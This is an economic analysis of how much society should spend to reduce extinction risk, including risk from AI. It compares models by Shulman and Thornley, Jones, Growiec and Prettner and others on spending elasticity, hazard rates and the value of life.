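Shulman and Thornley call 0.1 points a low bar and think 0.5 is a better estimate. That would make β about 490.

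If the first 0.064% of consumption spent on safety removes more than 0.064% of the hazard, later spending must achieve less per dollar, because nobody can remove more than the whole hazard. The estimate is that it removes 5.4%, about 85 times that threshold. The estimate could therefore be up to about 85 times too high and still imply diminishing returns. Trammell and Aschenbrenner claim that it could be wrong by three orders of magnitude, but their own numbers don't support so large a margin.

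Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine an enormous number of worlds like ours in 2025, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. No trial or historical record supports this figure of 0.1 percentage points. By "catastrophe" they mean an event that kills at least 5 billion people, which humanity might well survive. About $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion they itemise goes to biological defence and at most $10 billion to AI, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk. It is therefore hard to tell from one figure for the whole programme how much spending would lower each risk.

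### What a high β would change

Under constant elasticity, a higher β makes the hazard fall faster, but only up to a rate of g(γ − 1). With a very high β, people have to give up very little consumption for safety, so consumption grows at almost the full 2% a year, and at γ = 1.5 the hazard falls by almost 1% a year. The table uses the long-run rates, with α = 1, γ = 1.5 and g = 2%, and counts years from the start of safety spending.

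| β | Hazard falls per year | Consumption share after 100 years | Consumption share after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40% | 30% | 0.0006% |
| 10 | 0.86% | 75% | 6% |
| 87 | 0.98% | 97% | 71% |
| 490 | just under 1% | 99% | 94% |

A high β mainly makes safety cheap. A society that refuses to give up more than 90% of its potential consumption reaches that limit after about 190 years if β is 2 and about 6,700 years if β is 87.

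Safety spending would also start much earlier. If β were 87 and the simulation's other values were unchanged, the planner would already give up about 3.5% of consumption. The hazard would be about 0.005% a year instead of 0.11%, and the chance of lasting survival would be above 99% instead of 65%. These figures follow from the planner's rule and are not in the paper.

Governments spend far less than 3.5% of consumption on preventing extinction, so either they spend too little or the figure of 87 is too high. Shulman and Thornley think governments spend too little. They calculate that cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. Even at $7 million a life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, and with a discount rate of 7%, the benefit would be worth $646 billion, well above the cost of $400 billion.

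### The first dollars and the last

The $400 billion programme reduces the consumption share only from 100% to 99.936%, so the estimate provides no information about the much higher levels of safety spending that determine the long-run outcome.

Shulman and Thornley's judgment fits a constant β of 87, but it would fit equally well if, for instance, only a tenth of the hazard responded to spending and the first $400 billion removed more than half of that tenth. Ten programmes of that size would cost 0.64% of consumption and remove 43% of the hazard if β stayed at 87. They would remove only 10% if spending could not reduce the rest, and lasting survival would then be impossible. A second or third programme would begin to show which case is true, but only if someone could measure its effect on a risk of 1 or 2% a decade.

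### Ten years of spending on AI risk

Jones does not assume a constant elasticity. In the March 2025 draft of his paper, the chance that AI causes extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀·e^(−αNx)

Here x and α have new meanings: x is safety spending per person, and α is the effectiveness of that spending. N is the number of people, δ₀ is the risk without any spending, and φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove. The first term is therefore the risk that no amount of spending can remove.

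Jones sets the effectiveness of spending by asking what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on it. His baseline assumption is half, so a second year's GDP would remove half of what was left. The best policy in the baseline is to spend 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years, or 1.58 years of GDP in total. This removes two-thirds of the removable risk and lowers the total risk from 1% to 0.67%. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

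| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
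| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The optimal safety budget is smaller than the baseline both when spending does little to lower the risk and when it lowers the risk very effectively. A large optimal budget is therefore not evidence that safety spending is effective.

Jones also runs ten million simulations with randomly drawn parameters. The share of the risk that spending can remove ranges from 0 to 100%, and spending a year's GDP removes between 0 and 99% of that share. These ranges reflect near-total ignorance about what the money would achieve. The best budget averages 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in a third of the simulations, usually because the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), the published chapter, repeats the main conclusion that in most of the cases considered, spending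 at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations count for nothing.

In Jones's baseline, if society gave up 1% of consumption for ten years, the total risk would fall by about 3.4%, compared with 58% if β were 87. His elasticity also falls as spending rises. It starts at about 3.5, is about 1.5 at the optimal budget, and approaches zero as spending rises further, because only the part of the risk that spending can't reduce remains. Neither paper makes this comparison. Both sets of numbers are informed guesses, so for now the choice between them depends largely on temperament.

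Jones's model also cannot show whether the risk eventually falls to zero. It assumes that people face the risk only once, which makes the total risk finite however little society spends. If the same decade repeated indefinitely, with a 0.67% risk remaining after spending each time, society would have a 51% chance of lasting a thousand years and no chance of lasting forever.

In conference slides titled *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari makes the related criticism that a one-period choice leaves out how people learn about the danger while they are deciding how far to adopt the technology. He also doubts that safety spending and the pace of AI development are separate decisions, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect development too.

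### Spending on asteroids

Asteroid defence is one of the few cases in which governments have paid to reduce an extinction risk and then tested the result. In 2022 NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid as a test. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones, Chevalier (2025) uses this programme to ask how much governments will actually pay.

Chevalier puts the yearly chance of an asteroid strike fatal to the United States, or a large part of it, at 2.4 in a million. She guesses that American spending of about $3 billion, a generous total, has halved that. Over ten years this lowers the risk to each of 340 million people by 12 in a million, saving about 4,000 lives in expectation. The government has therefore paid about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses. She notes that this cost would be higher if returns to spending diminish, or if the test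 went better than NASA had expected.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, undervaluing survival by a factor of ten cut the chance of lasting survival from 65% to 11%. Public indifference doesn't seem to explain the low spending. In a 2023 Pew survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's top priority and only 9% opposed it. She suggests that voters may be poor at judging very small probabilities, or may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. Countries can also leave asteroid defence to others, as nearly all of them outside the United States and Europe do.

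An elasticity measured on the first dollars spent can be badly misleading, as the same numbers show. Three billion dollars is about 0.0005% of ten years' world consumption. If spending that much halved the asteroid risk, the method that gave a β of 87 would give about 145,000 for asteroids. At that elasticity, giving up 1% of consumption would divide the risk by a number with more than 600 digits. The first few billion paid for telescopes and a test of something nobody had tried before, and the next few billion can't buy that again.

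### How much risk a planner would accept

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, revised in April 2026, Growiec and Prettner instead ask how much extinction risk a planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. In their model, consumption grows by 1.75% a year if there is no AI takeover, and AI poses no extinction risk. A takeover makes growth much faster but may cause human extinction. The table gives their results for 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, except for the second row, which is a new calculation.

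| Form of the risk | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single risk at the start: highest acceptable chance | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| The same, if a year of life is worth four years' consumption | 67% | 21% | 11% |
| Certain extinction at a known date: earliest acceptable date | 42 years | 196 years | 379 years |
| Hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption: acceptable rise per doubling | 0.06 points a year | almost none | almost none |
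| Hazard rises towards a ceiling: highest acceptable ceiling | 1.7% a year | 0.009% a year | 0.00004% a year |

Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner with γ above 1 should reject the technology unless it is almost completely safe, because people who are already rich gain little from faster growth.

A higher γ makes the planner more cautious, but how much more depends on where consumption starts. Their results for a single risk can be reproduced exactly by assuming that today's consumption is 47,000 times the level at which life is no better than death. This would happen if they entered consumption in dollars a year and left that level at one dollar. At γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 4 times. With a value of 4, the planner would accept a 21% chance of immediate extinction, not 0.28%, and would tolerate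 a constant hazard of up to 0.8% a year. The claim that almost no risk is acceptable therefore depends on the extreme starting point.

In the last two rows, extinction is certain even at the levels the planner accepts, though it will probably come late.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate what complete safety would be worth. At γ = 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This result is less sensitive to the assumed value of life, since valuing a year of life at four years' consumption only lowers it to about 75%. But it measures how much people would pay for perfect protection and doesn't show whether anyone can provide it.

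### Is γ above 1?

If the elasticity β is constant, lasting survival requires γ above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Hall (1988), Lucas (1994) and Chetty (2006) as evidence that it is, and Growiec and Prettner rely on a similar list in *The Economics of p(doom)*. These economists study how people shift consumption between years, how markets price risky assets and how people trade work against pay. These choices all involve fairly modest changes in consumption. Growiec and Prettner concede that the value of γ that describes them may not describe humanity's attitude to its own extinction.

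Evidence on the value of life is closer to the point, because the planner's rule depends on how that value changes as people get richer. Economists infer the value of a statistical life from choices such as how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. If a year of life is worth r years of consumption, then in these models a 1% rise in consumption raises the value of life by

γ + 1/r per cent

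Lashkari takes r to be about 6 and cites studies in which the value of life rises by 0.5 to 1% for each 1% rise in income. Subtracting 1/r, or about 1/6, gives a γ of roughly 0.3 to 0.8. γ would be above 1 only if the value of life rose by more than about 1.17% for each 1% rise in income. At Trammell and Aschenbrenner's values, γ = 1.5 and r = 4, it would rise by 1.75%.

Some evidence suggests that γ is above 1. Costa and Kahn (2004), in *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940–1980*, found that in the United States the value of life rose by 1.5 to 1.7% for each 1% rise in national income per person. With r at 6, that makes γ about 1.3 to 1.5. Lashkari lists their study among his sources, although its estimate lies well outside his range. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, argue that the growing share of income Americans spend on health is what we should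 expect if the value of extra consumption falls quickly as people get richer. That fits a γ above 1, but it is weaker evidence, because spending could also have grown as medicine became able to do more.

Estimates that the value of life rises by less than 1% for each 1% rise in consumption are a bigger problem for Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model than a low γ. In the model's utility function, the value of life rises by more than 1% whatever γ is, as long as life is worth living. So if the true figure is 0.5%, the function itself is wrong. People would then pay a smaller share of their income for a given cut in risk as they became richer, whereas the hazard falls in these models because they pay a larger share.

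The level of r also puts a lower bound on γ. When γ is below 1, r cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the American estimate of 5 requires a γ above 0.8, and an r of 6 requires one above about 0.83. Both values are consistent with a γ of 0.9.

The evidence does not clearly show that γ is above 1. Estimates based on how Americans' valuations changed over decades suggest that it is, and they are arguably more relevant, since the models describe a whole society growing richer over time. Lashkari's range is evidence against this. All of these estimates come from people at or below today's standard of living, while the long-run results depend on γ at levels of consumption hundreds or thousands of times higher.
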